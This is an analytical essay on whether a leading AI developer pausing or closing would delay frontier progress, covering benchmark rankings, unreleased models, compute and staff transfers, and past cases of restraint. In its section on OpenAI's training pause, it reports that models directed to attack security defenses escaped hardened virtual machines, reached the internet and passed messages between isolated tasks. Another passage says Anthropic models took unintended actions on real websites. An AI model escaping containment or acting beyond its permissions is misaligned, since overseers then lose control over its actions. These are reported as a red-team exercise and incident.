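Artificial Analysis had good reasons to change the questions. It removed some that had become too easy and others that were public, which models may have seen in training. Epoch models the relation between ability and benchmark score as an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so differences in ability are harder to see on an easy test. On a standard S-shaped curve, a small gain in ability raises the score only about a fifth as much at 95% as at 50%. Two models scoring 95% and 96% could be as far apart in ability as two scoring 50% and 55%.

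Benchmarks that the top models have nearly maxed out make the leader look less far ahead, and more replaceable, than it is. Developers can create the same effect by tuning their models for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

### Different leaders for different work

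An overall score also hides large differences between skills. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the index but led only four of the nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it by three points on a separate index for coding agents, which are models that write and run code largely on their own. In a test of long office projects, Carbon was behind models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, none of which was near the top overall.

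In November, the leader depended on who ran the test. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, but GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of it in building interactive 3D scenes, robotics and computer-based scientific research. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), but found it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, biology and the automation of AI research.

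A developer can support a claim to leadership by comparing its model with rivals' weaker ones. Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 4 Neon compares it with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, neither of which is its developer's highest-scoring model. Neon comes out ahead on most of the first few benchmarks. The comparison may be fair to customers, because the stronger models can be much more expensive, but it isn't evidence that Google leads the field.

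Whether a leader is replaceable depends on the skill. In the simple model where rivals follow the leader's path, only the leader in a given skill can delay the frontier in that skill. If Anthropic leads in coding and OpenAI in robotics, each could delay progress in the skill it leads by stopping, whichever has the higher average. Coding and AI research probably deserve more weight than other skills in this debate, because developers use them to build the next model. In the Artificial Analysis index, coding has a quarter of the weight, and none of the nine tests is specifically about AI research.

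### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these rankings are mostly based on models that customers can use, or soon will, so they have to be corrected for unreleased ones. The correction is simple in principle. If the leader holds a finished model for some months before releasing it, its real lead is longer than its public lead by that time. If the second developer also holds its model back, the real lead is shorter by that developer's waiting time:

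real lead = public lead + leader's waiting time - follower's waiting time

Suppose the leader finishes a model, holds it for a month, and releases it six weeks before its rival releases one. If the rival held its model for three months after finishing it, the rival finished first by more than two weeks, despite releasing second.

On April 23, 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro gave OpenAI a public lead of 5.8 points over Anthropic. But Anthropic's research staff had been using the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview since at least March, so Anthropic may have been level or ahead.

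By the summer the positions had reversed. Claude Fable 5 was first on Epoch's index in July and August, while OpenAI was showing an unreleased model to the White House. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra contributed to advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers about a month later. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was ahead in July, because they don't know what Anthropic had by then.

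In late November, Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If both wait about equally long before releasing a model, the public lead is still a fair estimate of the real one, although the frontier is further along than any ranking shows. If their waiting times differ by two months, that difference is larger than several of the leads in Epoch's data.

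Safety measures can further distort the public rankings. Because of its pause on general releases, Anthropic could fall in the rankings while its internal models kept improving. Safeguards may also lower a released model's score. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to older models, which wrote about 4% of the output.

Amodei knows how good Anthropic's unreleased models are but probably has only partial information about those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His estimate of the gap, "rarely more than a few months apart," is therefore better evidence than an outsider's guess, but it is still partly a guess. Other chief executives who call their own companies replaceable probably also have only partial information about their rivals' unreleased models.

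### How many developers are close behind

The gap to third place matters once two developers consider slowing down together, as Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to do.

In mid-August, OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a point apart on Epoch's index, with scores of 161.7 and 162.5. Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta came next, with scores between 155 and 157.5. The leaders had passed those scores in February and March, which put the six developers between five and just over six months behind. "A few months apart" was accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic but slightly understated the gap for Meta and xAI, which were each about six months behind.

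By November, Google DeepMind had left that group, with its best model one point behind OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index. Other developers were probably still well behind. On October 27, the top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's Argon was next at 50, so Meta and xAI had nothing above 50. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reached 50 by early September, which put Meta and xAI at least seven weeks behind, and possibly much more.

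If every American developer stopped, the delay would be roughly, at most, the time by which Chinese developers trail them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind since January 2026. Both figures would underestimate the delay if these developers rely on learning from American models.

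The number of close rivals matters even more where luck decides who makes a breakthrough. In the random-arrival model, if three equally capable developers have an expected wait of 24 months, losing one raises it to 36. With eight, losing one raises it only to about 27. The real figure is somewhere in between, since the companies behind the top three do substantial research but probably have a smaller chance of making the breakthrough first.

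After Google's recovery, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer have delayed progress at the frontier for long by stopping together, unless Google had stopped too. If both had stopped for good in mid-August, the public scores suggest that the next developer might have needed about five months to catch up, although Google's unreleased Gemini 4 models would have shortened that. If they had stopped in mid-November, Google could have taken over within weeks.

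## Where would a stopped developer's staff and compute go?

Google might also have sped up, because some of the staff and chips at OpenAI and Anthropic could have moved to it. How much rivals gain depends largely on whether the developer pauses or closes, because it keeps paying for its staff and chips during a pause but has to give up both if it closes. Google already owns some of the chips Anthropic uses.

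### Who uses the chips

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measured compute in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimate, in millions | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
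| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 16% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 10% |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier research and everything else. The figures are also a year old. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

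Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI chips at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half. If one of them closed, some of its chips would therefore go to companies that do no frontier research.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, whereas xAI owned most of its own before it joined SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. If Anthropic closed, the companies it rents from would decide who got the chips. Google would still own its chips if it closed DeepMind, and could use them in its other products or rent more of them to Anthropic.

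### Paying for chips without using them

A further amendment on November 10 raised Anthropic's compute commitments from about $895 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030. In the year from September 30, 2026, Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

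Some of these contracts are much more binding than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion as they deliver capacity, even if it doesn't use that capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Cape Fear Advisors found that another $213.8 billion is less certain, because a party can still cancel or because the supplier has yet to secure financing, facilities or permits.

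If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would still have the chips it was paying for. It could leave them idle, use them to serve more customers or do more safety research, or sublet them if its contracts allow. Only subletting would directly give its rivals more compute.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a company soon reassigns chips freed from one project to its other work. On August 7, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the compute going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the combined compute, and that the total dropped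 by only about 2%.

The figures cover one week and one kind of work, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI had also restricted only one model, not its whole research program. But the figures show that a developer could promise to pause work on one model, keep that promise, and still do nearly as much capability research as before. A promise to pause therefore has to cover how the developer may use its chips.

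A paused developer can keep its chips only as long as it can pay for them. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic's cash, which Mowshowitz put at $131 billion, would cover nearly two years of compute payments at the coming year's rate, before salaries and other costs. It could probably afford to pause for six months, but an indefinite pause would force it to close unless customers kept paying for its existing models.

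### If the developer closes

In an American bankruptcy, a company can reject compute contracts it no longer wants. The suppliers can then claim damages and rent the chips to somebody else. Anthropic's suppliers could also use the chips themselves. Google, Amazon and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and buy its products, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). They would have even less reason not to do so once Anthropic stopped renting the chips.

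Some rivals could use the chips better than others. Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and told investors that the software for dividing work among them took years of investment. A developer with software written for Nvidia chips would need time to adapt it to Amazon's, while Google DeepMind could use Google's chips without that delay.

Some of the computing capacity Anthropic has ordered might never be built. Several of its suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build data centers, and Anthropic warned that it might not receive its full order if that financing became unavailable. Nearly all of the uncertain $213.8 billion falls after September 2027. If Anthropic closed before then, lenders might withdraw from projects that had lost their main tenant. Chipmakers could sell the chips to other buyers, but those buyers would need buildings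 and electricity for them.

### SpaceX rents its chips to a rival

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to lease Anthropic all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had used to train its models. It holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip is counted as one H100, that is more than a third of the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025, and almost a fifth of what Anthropic was using then.

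Anthropic badly needed the chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. The company expected to have the new capacity within a month.

The lease is good evidence that a large block of chips can change hands quickly, and that a developer will rent chips to a stronger competitor. It's weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer stopped, because xAI hadn't stopped. Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that xAI had already moved its training to a newer data center, Colossus 2. Anthropic used the extra capacity to raise the limits on how much customers could use its coding product and its Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal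 to a six-month lease*, so the chips didn't go straight into frontier research. The extra capacity may still have helped Anthropic's researchers, if they no longer had to give up chips to customers.

SpaceX also kept a way to take the chips back. Under the terms published in June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites. After three months, either company could cancel with 90 days' notice. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". He also reserved the right to reclaim them if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but did not explain who would decide whether it had.

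The October terms bind both companies for longer, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total by sometime in 2029. Neither company can give notice on one agreement before January 2027, or on the other before March 2027. If Anthropic paused for two months in December 2026, SpaceX could not use the agreements' notice clause to take the chips back before the pause ended, though a year-long pause would give it plenty of time to do so.

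On May 29 the staff of the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied on June 1 that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a motive to say so, because it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic. But compute was scarce, and by September SpaceX was renting chips to Google too. If Anthropic closed, a direct competitor would very probably be using at least some of its Colossus chips within a few months.

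### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

A developer's staff can threaten to leave within days. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to put him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in charge of a new AI research group. In an open letter, employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had sided with the board that Friday.

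Few companies could absorb a competitor as completely as Microsoft could have absorbed OpenAI. It already supplied OpenAI's compute and had rights to much of its technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to carry on. If the staff had moved there together, progress at the frontier might have been delayed by only weeks or months.

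Altman returned as chief executive within five days, so nobody had to carry out the threat. Many employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI Employees Really, Really Did Not Want to Go Work for Microsoft* (2023). They also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The letter was an attempt to save OpenAI under Altman, so it is weak evidence of where the same people would have gone if the company had closed.

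If a developer stopped for safety reasons, some of its staff might refuse to work for a company that was still racing. Some people join Anthropic, for example, because they think it is more careful than its rivals. Other staff might leave even if the stop were only a pause, because they want to train frontier models. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so they could join a competitor almost at once, though they would have to leave code and trade secrets behind.

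At xAI, people left one or two at a time and went to different places. Six of its twelve founders had gone by February 2026, when Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within about a day of each other. Kyle Kosic had moved to OpenAI earlier, but Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm, and Christian Szegedy joined a much smaller company. Some of xAI's most experienced researchers therefore didn't strengthen any of its leading rivals. It's hard to tell how much the departures slowed xAI, which in the same period became part of SpaceX and began renting out its chips.

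### Do a few people make the difference?

If a handful of researchers account for most advances, where they go matters more than where everyone else goes. Small teams have produced some of the field's most important ideas. Eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, and four wrote the paper on OpenAI's first GPT model. Employers pay as if such people were very hard to replace. In 2024 Google reportedly spent about $2.7 billion on a deal with the startup Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper.

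But companies have lost important people and kept their lead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and OpenAI later released GPT-4, which led the field for almost a year. Anthropic took about three years to match OpenAI's best released model. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of prominent researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but a year later its best model was still about six months behind the leader's. Hiring prominent researchers may help a company reach the frontier, but in both cases catching up took more than a year.

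The work now also takes many more people. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and OpenAI credited hundreds of people for GPT-4. The person with the idea may be no easier to replace than before, but now needs a large organization to test it at full scale.

The sociologist Robert Merton offered a way to reconcile the two views in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that several people usually make the same discovery independently, or would have if one had not published first. On this view, a great scientist is someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken many other people. Losing such a person would not prevent any single advance, but it could delay many of them. In AI, delaying each of ten ideas by a few months could matter a great deal if the ideas build on one another, but hardly at all if rivals pursue them in parallel.

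### What happened when star scientists died

A leading researcher's contribution is hard to measure from job changes. Researchers often leave because a project is already going badly, so a decline afterward may have nothing to do with their absence. An unexpected death is closer to an experiment, because it removes a researcher for reasons unrelated to how the work was going.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang used this approach in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). They identified 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly, and compared their coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors were still alive. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The loss was greater for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's. Working in the same place mattered less, which suggests that the coauthors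 mainly lost the scientist's ideas.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, tracked whole fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. The stars' collaborators published less in those fields. Researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's ideas while the star was alive. They were also slower to enter fields where the star's collaborators still influenced funding and journals.

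These results suggest that stars are replaceable in a limited sense. Other people moved into the star's area, but they did different work from what the star would have done. If AI is similar, a leader's exit might slow the field's overall progress only a little but still change which methods it pursued. That could be good or bad for safety, depending on the methods.

There are good reasons not to apply the percentages directly to AI companies. A researcher who changes employers can bring along much of the knowledge that would be lost if they died, so the loss to the field should be smaller. Entry is harder in AI, because an outsider with a new idea may need hundreds of thousands of chips to compete. Closing a company would also break up hundreds of working relationships at once, which no single death does.

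A study of inventors comes closer to corporate research. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American tax and patent records to follow inventors after a co-inventor died young. Eight years later, the survivors' patents, weighted by citations, were 15% below what they would otherwise have been. The effect came from close-knit teams, apparently because people become more productive as they gain experience working together. A rival would lose much of that shared experience if it hired a stopped developer's researchers one by one, but would keep it if it hired them all together, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's staff.

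### When AI agents do more of the work

Evidence from human teams will become less relevant if AI agents do more of the research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was already using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay.

By October that figure had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's November follow-up. Over 250 working days, it would come to $600,000 per researcher, as much as many companies pay senior engineers, although the chips probably cost OpenAI less than list price. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

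In October the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to customers. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in, and that agents did very little high-level planning. People still choose what to work on, so a developer that lost its best researchers could not simply replace them with chips. But OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove the other bottlenecks.

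In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack estimates how much extra compute speeds up research. Parrack wrote it for Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but the gains diminish because not all research can happen in parallel. Parrack thinks a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This is close to a square-root rule, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. Gan uses the same rule in assuming that quadrupling compute doubles speed.

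If Anthropic closed and the other four American developers divided its end-of-2025 compute in proportion to what they already had, each would have 24% more. By the square-root rule, their research would go about 11% faster if they kept the same split of chips between research and customers. The same calculation gives a speedup of 18% if OpenAI closed and 5% if xAI did. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025. A company growing at that rate gains 24% in less than two months, so Anthropic's chips would put its rivals about that far ahead of their own plans for compute.

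Google DeepMind would gain much more if it got all of Anthropic's chips. Its compute would rise by 75% and its research would go about 32% faster. In the earlier worked example, where the leader was three months ahead and a year away from a capability, the follower had to become 25% faster to avoid any delay. A 32% speedup would be enough if Google had learned nothing from Anthropic and wouldn't ease off without its competition. With the spillovers and competitive pressure assumed in that example, Google would need a speedup of about 65%, which is more than all of Anthropic's chips would provide.

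When luck decides who makes a breakthrough, transferring a stopped developer's chips to its rivals would offset only part of the loss. Suppose there are five developers, including Anthropic, each developer's chance of success depends on the square root of its compute, and the expected wait for a breakthrough from any of them is 24 months. If Anthropic closed and its chips stood idle, the wait would rise to 30 months. If the other four shared the chips, it would be about 27. Five companies trying different approaches have a better chance in this model than four with the same total compute, because each company's extra chips bring diminishing returns.

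Parrack uses the relation between compute and research speed to argue that the United States has room to slow down. An American developer with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute could match the rival's research speed with less than a third of its own chips, and use the rest for safety work or serving customers. The United States as a whole has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips and American companies could not, or if China stole American models or obtained many more chips despite export controls.

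The leading American companies don't have this advantage over one another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 10% more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and the margin of error is large enough that Google may have had more. Under the square-root rule, if OpenAI cut its research compute to a third and Google kept its own unchanged, Google's research would be about 65% faster than OpenAI's. So one American developer can be easy for a domestic rival to replace, even though China would find it very hard to replace them all.

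## What happened when leading developers held back?

We can't predict from chip counts how rivals will behave when a leader holds back, but a few cases offer some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back at least twice, for reasons of safety or principle. In three of the four cases, someone else offered something similar within hours, weeks or months. The developers in those three cases withheld a product or service but kept building new models, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a leader stops development. Only OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 interrupted development.

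| What the developer held back | How long | When somebody else had the equivalent | Did others copy the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the full version of GPT-2, 2019 | Almost nine months | After about six months | Some researchers did |
| Anthropic: two military uses of Claude, February 2026 | No end date | Within hours, as a signed contract | OpenAI said it kept similar limits |
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months, until a comparable public model | After 16 days | Partly |
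| OpenAI: some training, and work on Astra, July 2026 onward | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Unclear, because the tests disagree | Anthropic kept releasing models |

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February 2019, the company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released two intermediate versions in May and August while it watched for misuse, and the full model on November 5.

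By then others had caught up. In August, Nvidia announced a similar model with more than five times as many parameters. The same month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full GPT-2, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The formula min(P, L) also applies to releases, if P is the time the developer waits and L is the time others need to offer the same thing. OpenAI waited almost nine months but delayed public access by only about six.

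A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI copied OpenAI's caution, at first giving the largest version of Grover, its fake-news generator, only to researchers who applied. But Salesforce fully released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that September. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had never stopped working on larger models, and GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, followed in 2020.

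### The Pentagon contract

In early 2026 Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which was already running Claude on its classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and on February 26 its CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop them. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defense contractors.

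Within hours, Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work earlier that week. Anthropic was almost perfectly replaceable as a contractor. Replacing Claude in daily use was harder, since Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses. After criticism, including from its own employees, it added clearer language on domestic surveillance within days. Critics said OpenAI's limits relied heavily on existing law and were weaker than the ones Anthropic had asked for. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have influenced the terms of OpenAI's agreement, although it didn't stop the Pentagon from getting a frontier model.

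The case is good evidence that a large customer can switch suppliers when several companies sell similar products. But no developer stopped training models, so it is poor evidence about the frontier. A company several months behind the leader could have served the Pentagon adequately but could not have replaced the leader's work on the next model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it gave access to a few dozen companies and organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers found them. The public did not get a comparable Anthropic model until June, when Claude Fable 5 was released.

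The best independent comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On April 30, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to rank the two models. OpenAI had started selling GPT-5.5 on April 23, with safeguards against misuse, so customers could buy a model with roughly the same hacking ability 16 days after Anthropic announced that it was holding back Mythos Preview.

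OpenAI must have been doing similar work at the same time, because 16 days is far too short to develop a frontier model in response to the announcement, and it couldn't have trained on the outputs of a model that was not on sale. This is strong evidence that Anthropic was replaceable for this capability. However, the 16 days don't reliably measure Anthropic's real lead, because outsiders don't know when each company finished its model.

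OpenAI partly copied Anthropic's restraint. A week after the Mythos announcement, it offered a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work only to vetted customers. But it had started vetting such customers in February, so Anthropic's example can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also sold the more capable GPT-5.5 to everybody. If Axios is right that the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, the government reacted more strongly than OpenAI did.

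Anthropic's research didn't slow down while it restricted the release of Mythos Preview, because its staff kept using the model. Withholding a model can even help a developer move faster. Anthropic was badly short of chips that spring, and not serving Mythos to the public freed chips for other uses. Rivals also had fewer of the model's outputs to learn from. A restricted release may protect the public from a dangerous capability for a few weeks, but it could also lengthen the developer's lead.

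### OpenAI interrupts its training

OpenAI's pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. It was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The two weeks in that headline cover only one part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes several stops of different lengths:

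- Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one by one.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers.
- On August 7 it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved to those systems first.
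- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while smaller runs tested the new safeguards.

OpenAI may have held back its largest run for much longer than two weeks. On October 23 it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes its return to frontier training with stronger defenses. OpenAI had directed its best models to attack those defenses, and the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

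Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is less than three hours' worth of OpenAI's planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026. The new monitoring and the research delays probably cost more. But OpenAI moved most of Astra's idle chips to other models within a week, so it gave up much less research than the word "pause" suggests.

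GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI tightened its security. Whether a rival already had an equivalent model depends on which version of the Artificial Analysis index is used. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, was level with Astra on the September version but well behind on the October version. On the October version, Anthropic did not match Astra until October, with Claude Opus 5.5.

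The effect on the frontier, counting unreleased models, is just as uncertain. If OpenAI was ahead of everyone in July, a complete two-week pause could have delayed the frontier by up to two weeks, and holding back the largest run could have added to that. If Anthropic had an equally good internal model, OpenAI's pause may have delayed nothing. OpenAI's progress did not stop for long. Five days after Astra's release, the company revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

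The pause is better evidence about how slowing down affects the company that does it. The July Axios article that described a consensus against slowing down alone also reported Altman saying that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. Six weeks later, OpenAI shared first place on a leading index. The pause may well have set OpenAI back, as the company says, but not enough to push it out of the top group.

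Rivals didn't obviously follow OpenAI's example. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while OpenAI's largest run was probably still on hold. In October, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet, much as OpenAI had isolated its riskier workloads, but it did so after its own models had taken unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI had also been following its own framework, which, Forlini notes, committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, so it would have had a reason to slow Astra even if no other company had existed.

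### Nine hours in September

The fastest public agreement among rivals came on Saturday, September 12, after Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. in Washington calling on the industry to slow down. According to Berkowitz, who timed the replies, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

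Only Altman made a specific promise. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to Huamani and Chan. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, but a social media post doesn't commit either company to a policy. Meta was not among the four companies in Berkowitz's account.

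Amodei's essay may have prompted these replies without changing many minds. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and OpenAI had already slowed its own training. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centers. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei had commercial motives too, and called the essay a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

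All four companies were also under the same political pressure. Four days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had announced he was leaving and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company worried about that would have endorsed a moderate plan no matter who wrote it.

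The Trump administration opposed a slowdown. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week, arguing that China wouldn't. The companies could therefore expect some political credit for supporting a slowdown, but they couldn't count on the government to make their rivals slow down too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given outside evaluators access, though on different terms. Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18 in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On October 15, it began giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organization,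 as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on September 22. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published their findings. OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

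The terms for METR's team at Anthropic come mainly from Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The terms for OpenAI come from the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

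| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
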